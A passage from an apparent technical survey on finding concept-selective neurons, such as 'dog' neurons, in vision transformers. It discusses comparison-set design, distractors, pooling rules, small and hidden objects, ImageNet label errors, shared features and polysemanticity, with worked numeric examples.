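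The average RCS was 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks. This conflicts with Ghiasi and colleagues' suggestion that transformers depend less on backgrounds, but the measurements may be compatible. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.8 when the background is damaged and 0.7 when the object is damaged has an RCS of 0.2, while a model with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.3 has an RCS of 0.33. The first model is more accurate with a damaged background, but its RCS is lower because it is also accurate with a damaged object. Both studies are consistent with transformers extracting more from the surroundings when the object is missing or damaged.

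*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tests three versions of ViT-B/16 by removing one patch token $k$ at a time and recording the drop in the model's confidence in the correct class, $\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$. It then divides the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box.

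For correctly classified images, the average ratio was 0.64 for a supervised model, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO, a forerunner of DINOv2. So how much the same architecture relies on surroundings can depend on its training. Among several hundred images with high ratios, Kang and colleagues found watermarks and secondary objects. In sports pictures, for example, the models tended to focus on the people instead of the labelled object. Some high ratios came from poorly drawn boxes, so a high ratio does not prove that the model used a spurious feature.

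Chen and colleagues looked for spurious features in ViT-B/16, using a second network that had learned features from it. They searched for features that connect strongly to a class's main feature but are rarely active together with it across three image collections. The search found bird feeders for the hummingbird class and graffiti for the freight car class. They also found features that often accompany a class but connect only weakly to it. Such features would have high coverage in a search based on activations, even though the model hardly uses them for that class.

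### Matching and stratifying the comparison images

The simplest remedy is to include the distractors in the comparison set. For dogs, this means leashes hanging on hooks, empty lawns and people walking alone. (Images of related subjects, such as cats and wolves, help with the separate problem of shared features.)

The choice of comparison images can change the false-alarm rate. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured this in a convolutional scene classifier. Two neurons associated with "building" were both active on 43.4% of Google images without buildings, but on 11.5% of such images from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. The pair was active on 80.2% of Google images with buildings. With that hit rate, its AUC would be 0.68 against the Google comparison images and 0.84 against those from ADE20K. For a neuron associated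 with "buffet", the false-alarm rate was lower on Google images (32.7%) than on ADE20K (40.1%).

If suitable images are scarce, a researcher can give more weight to the ones already in the set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparison images contain leashes. To match the 80% rate among the dog images, each of these 50 needs a weight of 16 and each of the others a weight of about 0.21. Leashes are then equally common in both sets when the AUC is calculated, but the estimate is much noisier. The weighted set is only about as informative as 78 equally weighted images, so a few odd photographs of leashes could change the ranking.

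Stratifying avoids the need to match the rates. The researcher divides both sets into images with leashes and images without, and computes the AUC separately in each group. This also exposes a neuron that matching misses, one that is active only when a dog and a leash appear together:

| AUC | Leash neuron | Dog neuron | Leashed-dog neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comparison images | 0.875 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
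| Comparison images with 80% leashes | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Only images with leashes | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Only images without leashes | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The neuron for leashed dogs outranks the dog neuron even when the images are matched. The dog neuron ranks first if each neuron is scored by the lower of its two AUCs, one for images with a leash and one for images without.

Chen and colleagues applied a related idea to birds in CLIP ViT-B/32. They listed the features involved in the model's predictions on water backgrounds and on land backgrounds, then treated features in both lists as bird features and features in only one as background features. Replacing the background features with their mean values raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 0.48 to 0.71, but lowered accuracy for landbirds on land from 0.98 to 0.95. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen active features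 lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 0.22, so the choice of features mattered. However, this method may label some bird features as background. Waterbirds usually appear on water in this dataset, so a feature specific to waterbirds could be in only the water list.

Matching and stratifying both require someone to recognise the distractor and label it in every image. A search that controls only for leashes can still return a neuron that responds to lawns. Stratifying by several distractors also leaves few images in each group. Five yes-or-no distractors produce 32 groups, so 400 dog images would average 12 or 13 per group, and some groups may be empty.

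### Pasting the subject or removing it

One way to control for backgrounds without a list of distractors is to cut dogs out of their photographs and paste them onto randomly chosen backgrounds. If the comparison set uses the same backgrounds without dogs, the background no longer predicts whether an image shows a dog.

Pasting a dog onto new backgrounds may make a neuron respond to the hard edge around the cut-out or to mismatched lighting, which would appear only in the positive set. Pasting other objects onto the comparison images in the same way puts similar edges in both sets. Anything attached to the dog, such as a collar, remains a distractor. Images of dogs floating in kitchens or car parks are also unlike the model's usual images, so a neuron that responds well to dogs in ordinary photographs may respond less to the pasted ones.

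The opposite approach keeps the photograph and removes the dog. Each photograph then serves as its own comparison image. If $s_{ij}$ is neuron $j$'s pooled activation on dog image $i$ and $s'_{ij}$ is its activation after the edit, the average effect of the edit is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in \text{pos}} \big(s_{ij} - s'_{ij}\big).$$

A neuron that responds only to leashes should have $D_j$ close to zero if the leash is still visible, while a dog neuron should have a clearly positive $D_j$. Ranking neurons on different scales requires dividing $D_j$ by each neuron's standard deviation, as with the mean difference.

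Covering the dog with plain grey or black is the easiest edit, but the covered area can itself change activations. Kang and colleagues avoid this by deleting the tokens for the dog's patches, which is possible because a vision transformer accepts sequences of any length. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors, so the model still has information about their original locations. However, deleting tokens can change the result of pooling. Suppose a background neuron has an activation of 0.5 on 176 patches and 0 on the 20 that show the dog. Deleting those 20 raises its mean from 0.45 to 0.5, although no activation has changed. Dividing by the original 196 patches prevents this.

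All of the dog's patches should also be deleted together. If a neuron can detect the dog from either its head or its tail, deleting only one may have little effect.

Inpainting replaces the dog with a background made by an image generator. The result looks more natural than a grey patch, but the generator may add a new object or leave part of the dog behind. Editing an equally large area elsewhere in the photograph is a useful control for all of these methods. If that edit lowers a neuron's activation as much as removing the dog does, the drop is weak evidence that the neuron responds to dogs.

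### Checking where the neuron is active

A researcher can also keep the images unchanged and check whether the neuron is active on the dog. This requires an outline of the dog, called a mask, and the neuron's activation map before pooling.

*Network Dissection* (2017) turned this comparison into a score for convolutional networks. For each unit, it sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. If $M_j(x)$ is that area for unit $j$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the mask for concept $c$, the score is

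$$\text{IoU}_{j,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_j(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_j(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The original method needs hand-drawn masks, but Feucht and Bau describe a later version that gets its masks from a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically. That version uses the highest 1% of activations.

Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04 (*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, 2022). *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method because few units exceed even this low threshold and overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

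The fixed threshold partly explains the low scores. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 images show a dog covering 49 of the image's 196 patches, dogs cover 4,900 patches in total. A neuron that is active on 0.5% of all patches is active on 980, so its IoU is only 0.2 even if all 980 are on dogs. The same neuron reaches an IoU of 0.04 with about 226 patches on dogs, or 23% of its active patches. This is well above the 2.5% expected by chance, but a neuron could pass with most of its activity on something else. For a dog search, it is clearer to report the share of active patches that fall on dogs, together with the share expected by chance.

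The type of outline matters too. A bounding box around a dog usually includes some lawn and part of the leash. Kang and colleagues compared boxes with exact masks and found that their ratios usually changed by less than 0.05, but by more for diagonal or thin objects. Even an exact mask cannot distinguish a dog neuron from a collar neuron, because the collar lies within the dog's outline. In an example from Singla and Feizi, a neuron's heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Altering the image to raise the neuron's activation made the wires more prominent, which suggested that the neuron responded to them.

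Attention makes the location check less reliable in vision transformers, because it lets a patch carry information from elsewhere in the image. A dog neuron can fail the check because it is active on a patch of lawn several patches away from the dog, while a leash neuron that is active on the dog's patches can pass as a dog neuron. Maps from the last block are unsuitable for this check, since attention has mixed information across the patches by then.

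Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, measured how often features in CLIP ViT-L/14 activate in a different part of the image from the evidence for them. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. One feature, which they labelled "despair", activated most strongly on a patch of floor, but the evidence for it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and found that such mismatches were rare before layer 9 but occurred in about 14% of the features in layer 22. The share may differ for individual neurons, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

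Attribution locates the evidence for a feature by tracing its activation back through the network and scoring each input patch by its contribution. To check the scores, researchers started with a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The feature's activation returned faster when patches were ranked by attribution than when they were ranked by the feature's own activation. A dog neuron that is active on patches of lawn can therefore still pass the location check if the attribution scores are highest on the dog. Attribution requires a backward pass for each feature and image, so it suits a short list of candidates better than all 36,864 neurons.

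## Subjects that are small, hidden or secondary in the image

A good dog neuron can score too low in a search for dog neurons, usually because the dogs in the positive set are small, partly hidden or not the main subject. If a dog covers only a few patches, pooling dilutes its activations. If a sofa hides part of the dog, the visible patches may match the neuron's template less well, so the activations are low even before pooling. A dog at the edge of a wedding photograph may be large and in full view, with high activations in its patches, but the class token mostly carries information about the wedding.

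### Small subjects

Suppose a dog neuron in ViT-B/16 has an activation of 4.0 on every patch that shows a dog and 0 on all others, while a diffuse neuron has an activation of 0.2 on every patch of every image.

| Neuron and image | Mean | Mean of top 20 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog neuron, dog on 100 patches | 2.04 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Dog neuron, dog on 20 patches | 0.41 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Dog neuron, dog on 6 patches | 0.12 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
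| Diffuse neuron, any image | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If a dog covers $n$ of the image's 196 patches, the dog neuron's mean is $4n/196$. This is below the diffuse neuron's mean when the dog covers fewer than 10 patches, or about 5% of the image. The diffuse neuron would then rank above the dog neuron by positive mean, and strict intersection could drop the dog neuron because of one photograph with a tiny dog.

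Subtracting the comparison mean removes the diffuse neuron but doesn't restore the lost signal. Suppose the dog neuron's mean also varies between images for reasons unrelated to dogs, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1. A dog on 100 patches adds 2.04 to the mean, which gives an AUC of almost exactly 1. A dog on 6 patches adds 0.12, and the AUC falls to 0.81.

Even the maximum of 4.0 is probably too high for such a small dog. Six patches contain 1,536 pixels, about as many as a square 39 pixels wide, so the neuron has less detail to respond to.

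### Accuracy by object size

Most studies of the effect of object size measure the predictions of whole models, not the responses of single neurons. *CIVET* (2025) tested vision-language models on objects at their regular size and at a quarter of it, and accuracy was lower at the smaller size in most cases. *DetailCLIP* (2022) sorted photographs by the share of the image that their largest object covers, and CLIP became steadily worse at matching pictures with text as the maximum share decreased.

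Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping*, report separate results for images in which a box around the object covers at most 20% of the image. They used 12,419 images from ImageNet and 5,794 of 200 bird species. They tested a supervised model trained on ImageNet labels and CLIP, which matched each image to the class names.

| Model | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small objects | Birds, all | Birds, small |
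|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.60% | 57.75% | 56.51% | 55.54% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.15% | 64.78% | 63.08% | 62.16% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 81.72% | 68.89% | – | – |

Accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points for small objects in ImageNet but by only about one point for small birds, probably because every possible answer in the bird test is a bird. In ImageNet, the surroundings can suggest a different class. In one picture of a canoe, for example, the large area of water led CLIP to choose another water-related class. Much of the loss may therefore come from the surroundings rather than from the object's small size. The 20% limit for counting an object as small is also generous, since it allows a box of up to 39 patches.

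### Hidden and secondary subjects

Hiding part of a subject can silence a neuron, because the nonlinearity turns a moderate loss of evidence into a large drop in activation. Suppose a patch that shows a dog's face has $\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} = 5$ and the neuron's bias is −3. The input to GELU is 2 and the activation is 1.95. If a cushion hides part of the face and halves the dot product to 2.5, the input is −0.5 and the activation is −0.15. No pooling rule can recover this signal, because no patch contains it.

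Whether a neuron responds to a partly hidden subject depends on which part is hidden. A neuron for dogs' faces may be inactive on a dog with its back to the camera, while one for fur still responds. Grouping images by visible area alone mixes images like this with images of dogs that are far away, so it helps to record whether the face is visible.

When an object is secondary in the image, the class token loses more information about it than the object's own patches do. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) trained classifiers to detect objects from different tokens. For objects that the image's caption mentions, accuracy in the final layer was 1.00 from the class token and 0.99 from the average of the object's patches. For objects that the caption leaves out, it was 0.87 from the class token and 0.93 from the patch average.

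The same bias appears in CLIP's image embedding, which the vision transformer versions compute from the class token. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke down the embeddings of two pictures of a dog and a table into weighted concepts. "Dog" had a high weight when the dog was in the centre but not when it was at the edge. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that an image's embedding moves further from each object's name as the number of objects grows. With more than six to eight objects, the names fit the image about as poorly as they fit random noise.

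However, an image's embedding can still contain information about a subject when it matches the subject's name only weakly. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers to read the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's embeddings of computer-generated scenes. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, which was still well above chance.

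This bias can also affect automatic labels. In CLIP-Dissect, a photograph with a dog in the background counts only weakly towards the label "dog", so a neuron that responds to background dogs could get a label for whatever is in the foreground.

### Relying on the strongest patches

Max pooling avoids dilution, but it uses only one patch, so it works only if the strongest patches are reliable. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested this for concept vectors in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. A concept vector is a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the space of token vectors, and a token $\mathbf{z}$ has the score $\mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{v}$ for that concept. They built the vectors by methods such as averaging the tokens that show the concept or training a linear classifier to separate them from other tokens.

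In their main image tests, Goldberg and colleagues ran CLIP ViT-L/14 and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that accepts images, on COCO (everyday scenes), Pascal (labelled objects and parts) and OpenSurfaces (labelled materials). They also tested Llama and another language model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, on essays, software reviews and Reddit comments.

Tokens inside and outside a concept had heavily overlapping scores. On OpenSurfaces, even at the best depth, only about 40% of the tokens that showed a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. Yet most images of the concept had at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues call these high-scoring tokens SuperActivators, and they predict that a concept is present if an image contains one. This amounts to taking the highest token score in each image and applying a high threshold.

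The table shows F1 scores for vectors from linear classifiers. Each pooling method used the layer and threshold that worked best for each concept on separate validation data.

| Model and dataset | Mean over tokens | Class token | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| CLIP, Pascal | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| CLIP, OpenSurfaces | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama, COCO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

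For Llama on COCO, the maximum scored 0.83, while the best alternative, asking the model directly whether the concept was present, scored 0.69. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold included more true tokens but also too many false ones.

Goldberg and colleagues explain the tail by attention heads that both read and write along the concept's direction. Without noise, such a head changes token $i$'s score $s_i$ to

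$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths of reading and writing. Tokens with high scores attend more to other tokens with high scores, so they gain more. Take ten tokens, eight with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and set $\gamma = \lambda = 0.5$. After one step the scores are 0.15, 1.29 and 2.48. The lower gap has grown from 1 to 1.14 and the upper gap from 1 to 1.20, so the top token pulls away fastest. If the process continued for long enough, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores would disappear. Real networks have too few layers to reach that point.

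In a test of this explanation, removing attention heads in order of their alignment with a concept reduced the gap between the strongest and the typical tokens more than removing heads in random order did. This held for 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model. The theory doesn't explain where the initial asymmetry comes from.

These results concern concept vectors and may not carry over to single neurons. A hidden unit also has a fixed direction, $\mathbf{w}_j$, but it was not chosen to fit a concept. A strict threshold might also help less with neurons. For features from sparse autoencoders, detection was about equally good for narrow and wide tails, probably because the autoencoders' training already suppresses weak activations. GELU similarly suppresses negative inputs.

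The results also suggest that the maximum depends on size more than the first table implies. According to a summary on DebugML, the research group's blog, fewer than one in five of a concept's tokens were SuperActivators in most samples. If each dog patch independently had a 10% chance of a very high activation, a dog covering 100 patches would almost certainly have at least one. The chance would be 88% for a dog covering 20 patches and 47% for a dog covering 6. Similarity between neighbouring patches would lower these figures.

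### Unmarked subjects in the comparison set

Inconspicuous subjects also cause labelling errors. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so a picture labelled "fountain" can contain a dog that nobody recorded. If a search for dog neurons uses that picture as a non-dog comparison image because of its label, it counts a neuron's correct response to the dog as a false alarm.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found objects from several classes in 33.3% of them. Earlier efforts found between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues say their figure is higher because they initially tried to label every visible object. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the share at about 16% for ImageNet and 48% for ImageNetV2, a later test set with the same classes.

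An image's original ImageNet label may name a secondary object. Volkov and colleagues say the label usually came from the search query that found the picture. A positive set built from these labels can therefore include images where the concept is a secondary subject. About 12% of the labels are also wrong.

The effect on a search depends on the concept. Only a small part of the 33.3% will involve unlabeled dogs, but T-shirts and car wheels appear in the background of many pictures. ImageNet has no general class for people, so the comparison set in a search for "person" would contain many people.

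If a share $u$ of the comparison images contains unmarked dogs, and these activate a neuron as much as the marked dogs do, the measured AUC is

$$\text{AUC}' = (1-u)\,\text{AUC} + \frac{u}{2}.$$

With $u = 0.1$, an AUC of 0.94 falls to about 0.90. If every neuron's AUC fell in this way, their ranking would stay the same. But unmarked dogs tend to be small or secondary in the image, so AUC falls most for the neurons that respond to such dogs.

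For example, suppose two neurons are both active on 95% of images with a prominent dog and 2% of images without dogs. The neuron that responds to any dog is also active on 80% of images with an inconspicuous dog, while the neuron that responds mainly to prominent dogs is active on only 10% of them.

| AUC | Any dog | Prominent dog |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent dogs against images without dogs | 0.965 | 0.965 |
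| Prominent dogs against images of which 10% have an unmarked dog | 0.926 | 0.961 |
| Inconspicuous dogs against images without dogs | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The faulty comparison set ranks the better neuron lower because it finds dogs that the labels miss.

Data with several labels per image reduces the problem. COCO outlines every object from a fixed list of categories, including dogs, but doesn't help with a concept outside the list. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) used a strong classifier to label each region of the 1.28 million training images. This covers far more images than COCO, but the classifier may miss the same small objects as other models. CLIP is a risky choice for finding subjects that the labels leave out. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that the ten categories CLIP recognised worst were inconspicuous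 or usually accompanied other objects.

Even careful human labels miss some objects. Volkov and colleagues eventually told annotators to mark only the objects that stand out at first sight, because labels for tiny objects depended on how hard each person looked. Viewing the comparison images that most activate the leading neurons can reveal dogs that the labels missed. The researcher should remove these images and recalculate the scores of all neurons, since removing them for one neuron alone would favour that neuron.

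### Cropping and enlarging

Cropping an image to its subject makes the subject cover more patches. Saranrittichai and colleagues widen the box around the object from $w_0$ to $w_0 + \alpha(w - w_0)$, where $w$ is the width of the image, and usually set $\alpha$ to 0.2. For a dog 39 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, the crop is 76 pixels wide. When the crop is enlarged to 224 pixels, the dog covers about 50 patches instead of 6. If the neuron's activation is 4.0 on each patch the dog covers, its mean rises from 0.12 to about 1.05. The crop contains more detail only if it comes from a photograph with a higher resolution than the model's input.

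On ImageNet pictures with small objects, cropping raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 slightly, from 57.75% to 58.65%, and lowered that of the supervised ViT-B/16 from 68.89% to 68.42%. CLIP did worse with very tight crops ($\alpha \le 0.1$). Saranrittichai and colleagues suggest that models need an object's outline to be visible, and that supervised models benefit from the surroundings.

Volkov and colleagues measured larger losses. Their tight crops covered 33% of the image on average, while their wider crops, which extended as far as possible without including another labelled object, covered 82%.

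| Model | Full image | Largest object, tight crop | All objects, tight crops | Wider crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 87.75% | 78.46% | 55.44% | 74.41% |
| EVA-02, a supervised model | 91.43% | 80.64% | 57.95% | 77.81% |
| SigLIP2 | 88.54% | 81.45% | 69.24% | 77.95% |

Only part of the loss comes from missing context. On a full image, a model is correct if it names any of the labelled objects, while a crop usually has only one right answer. The tight crops of all objects also include many small ones that are hard to recognise in any setting. The column for the largest object is therefore a better guide to the loss for a typical subject, which is still 7 to 11 points.

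Cropping is useful early in a search, when the aim is to find neurons that respond to dogs at all. The comparison images need crops of similar sizes, or the two sets will differ in scale and sharpness. Cropping cannot show how a neuron responds to a small dog in a normal photograph. It also doesn't help when done after pooling, as in the search method of Dreyer and colleagues, because a picture whose small dog barely affects the pooled score is never cropped.

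Enlarging the whole image keeps the context. At 448 by 448 pixels, ViT-B/16 produces 784 patches, and the dog covers 24 instead of 6. The neuron's mean activation over all patches stays at 0.12, but the mean of its 20 highest activations rises from 1.2 to 4.0. *CIVET* found higher accuracy with images 672 pixels wide than with images 336 pixels wide. The larger grid needs new position vectors, which researchers usually interpolate from the old ones, and a neuron may behave differently at an image size not used in training.

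### Reporting scores by size

A single score can hide a neuron's failure on small subjects, especially if most of the positive images are close-ups. With COCO's outlines, a researcher can count the patches each dog covers and divide the positive images into groups, such as fewer than 10 patches, 10 to 39, and 40 or more. The AUC can then be calculated for each group against the same comparison images. Coverage can also be compared between groups, using one threshold for all of them. Each group needs enough images. With 50 images and a coverage of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.06, so a difference of 0.05 between two groups could easily be chance.

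Comparing the pooling rules within each group helps show why a neuron scores poorly. If its AUC for small dogs is low with the mean but high with the maximum, pooling is diluting the signal. If both are low, the activations are weak, and a better pooling rule won't help. Small dogs also tend to appear in busier scenes, so a low score may partly reflect clutter. Pasting the same dog at several sizes onto the same background, much as *CIVET* varies the size of its objects, separates the effect of size from that of clutter.

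An object's size is a poor measure of its importance in an image. In about 10% of ImageNet images, the models that Volkov and colleagues tested misclassified a crop of the largest object but recognised a crop of a smaller one, although some of these successes come from having several crops to choose from. Their labels mark an object as "dominant" if a person notices it immediately, regardless of its size. A researcher can therefore compare dominant dogs with non-dominant dogs of similar size to separate the effect of being secondary from the effect of being small.

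## Features shared between concepts

A search for dog neurons can return neurons that respond to features dogs share with other animals, such as fur, snouts or four legs, because these neurons are active on most dogs. This can happen even if every dog in the positive set is large and in full view. The checks for distractors don't rule out these neurons, because removing the dog from a photograph also removes its fur, and a fur neuron's activation map covers the dog much as a dog neuron's does.

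### Four neurons that score well for "dog"

Four kinds of neuron can reach the top of a list for "dog":

- A dog neuron responds to dogs of many breeds and to little else.
- A furry-animal neuron responds to a broader category that includes dogs, cats and rabbits.
- A fur neuron responds to a texture, whether it is on a dog, a coat or a rug. A neuron for a part, such as a snout, causes the same problem.
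- A polysemantic neuron responds to dogs and to something unrelated, such as brick walls.

Suppose each neuron is active on 90% of dog images, on 90% of images that show anything else it responds to, and on 2% of all other images. Among random images without dogs, 2% show other furry animals, 2% show fur without an animal and 2% show brick walls. The AUC then depends on the comparison images:

| Neuron | Random images | Cats and rabbits | Fur coats and rugs | Brick walls |
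|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Furry animal | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fur | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Dogs and brick walls | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Random images hardly separate the four neurons. The furry-animal neuron and the fur neuron both respond to cats and rabbits, which shows that neither is specific to dogs. Images of fur coats then distinguish the two, since only the fur neuron responds to them. Including hairless dogs in the positive set is another test for the fur neuron, which should be inactive on them.

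A polysemantic neuron that responds to dogs may also respond to an unrelated concept, such as brick walls, that researchers are unlikely to include in a search for dogs. The practical way to find the other concept is to run a large random collection of images through the model and look at the ones without dogs that activate the neuron most.

### Specificity depends on the comparison set

Take a fur neuron with an activation of 0.9 on every dog image and 0 on six comparison images without animals. Every dog image has a higher activation than every comparison image, so the AUC is 1.0. Now replace three of the six with cats that also activate the neuron at 0.9. Each dog image beats three comparison images and ties with three, so

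$$\text{AUC} = \frac{3 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{6} = 0.75.$$

With six cats, the AUC would be 0.5, the same as for a random neuron. Because the AUC depends on the comparison images, a claim that the neuron is specific to dogs means little without a description of them. The neuron is specific to dogs among pictures of cars and furniture, but not among pictures of mammals.

Adding cats doesn't always lower the AUC. If the cats activated the neuron at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the AUC and the average precision would both stay at 1.0, even with six cats, because every dog would still rank above every cat. A second measure helps here. Let $m_{\text{dog}}$, $m_{\text{cat}}$ and $m_{\text{random}}$ be the neuron's average activations on dogs, cats and random images. Then

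$$R = \frac{m_{\text{cat}} - m_{\text{random}}}{m_{\text{dog}} - m_{\text{random}}}$$

is the response to cats as a share of the response to dogs. With averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0, $R$ is 0.89, which shows that the neuron hardly distinguishes between the two animals.

A graded comparison set contains several groups of images at increasing distances from the concept. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so the tree can supply most of the groups. If the concept is dogs, the closest group is wolves and foxes, which are also under "canine". Next are cats and bears, under "carnivore", and then rabbits and cattle, under "mammal". Random images form the most distant group.

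A concept's lookalikes can be on distant branches of the tree, so the tree can't be relied on to find them. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the Komondor, a dog whose white coat resembles a mop. One version of ResNet-50 used the same mop-like concept to recognise both Komondors and mops. Lookalikes for dogs in general include plush toys, fur coats and statues of dogs. Others will turn up among the random images that most activate the leading candidates.

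It is best to report a separate AUC for each group. The AUC for the combined set is an average weighted by group size, so a large group of easy images hides a failure on a small group of hard ones. For example, an AUC of 0.99 on 900 random images and 0.5 on 100 cats gives 0.94 overall.

The researcher also has to decide which false positives matter. A neuron that responds only to dogs and wolves may be the best dog neuron in the model, and it would work well for studying pictures of pets, but not for studying how the model distinguishes huskies from wolves.

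### Broad or polysemantic?

Whether a neuron counts as broad or polysemantic depends on how narrowly a person defines concepts. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals but two at the level of species. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about models that combine images with text, since one higher-level concept can often cover several narrower ones.

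Researchers usually look for polysemantic neurons by grouping the images that activate each neuron most. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues grouped the top 100 images for neurons in Inception V3, a convolutional network. Neuron 35 had one group of apples and another of sports scenes. Neuron 1 had one group of general underwater scenes and another of scuba divers, but these merged with a looser threshold for joining groups. The number of concepts found therefore depended on the threshold the researchers chose.

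Dreyer and colleagues use a continuous measure instead. They divide a neuron's example images into two groups and add up the CLIP-style vectors in each. With $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ for the two sums, the polysemanticity score is

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2).$$

A neuron that responds to two concepts is scored as one minus the cosine similarity between their vectors. A neuron for dogs and cats scores 0.2 if their similarity is 0.8, and a neuron for dogs and brick walls scores 0.7 if theirs is 0.3. This avoids a yes-or-no decision, but it relies on the CLIP-style model producing similar vectors for similar things.

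Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, measure how much a neuron mixes concepts by multiplying three scores: how cleanly its top images split into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how much the clusters differ in meaning according to CLIP. In ResNet-50, later layers scored much higher than earlier ones. This may not mean that later neurons mix more concepts, because an early neuron that mixes two edge patterns would also get a low score, as its clusters wouldn't match any labelled category. If they do mix more, a neuron specific to dogs would be harder to find, since neurons for objects are mostly in later layers.

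### Describing a neuron as a weighted sum

All these measures use only a neuron's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a neuron's effect on the model comes from those images. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the impact $I_k(x)$ on every ImageNet validation image $x$, an average of the changes in accuracy and loss. After sorting the $n$ images from the highest activation to the lowest, they calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

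$$\text{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}.$$

| Images with the highest activations | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

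The 100 images that CLIP-Dissect uses for a label account for only about 1.5% of a neuron's impact, even though each has about eight times the average impact. The measure adds up absolute changes, so thousands of tiny effects, helpful or harmful, can outweigh a few large ones. The result shows that strong activations are a small part of what a neuron does, but it doesn't show that all the weaker ones are meaningful.

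A neuron's weaker activations can come from quite different images than its strongest ones. In ResNet-50, neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so labels based on the top images leave out the animals. Neuron 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, though the type of bird varies with the level.

A linear explanation describes such a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation on image $x$ is

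$$\hat{s}(x) = \sum_m w_m\, P(c_m \mid x),$$

where $P(c_m \mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c_m$. These probabilities come either from labels, including WordNet's broader categories, or from SigLIP. Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. They then build a short list, adding one concept at a time up to a maximum of ten, and stop when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough.

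For example, suppose a neuron has the explanation 0.9 × snow + 0.4 × dog. A search for "dog" uses 100 dog images without snow and 1,000 comparison images, ten of which show snow. The neuron would rank high, with an AUC of 0.99, even though its ten strongest images all show snow. A lookup by label would probably list it under "snow". The weighted sum includes both concepts and shows that the neuron responds less strongly to dogs.

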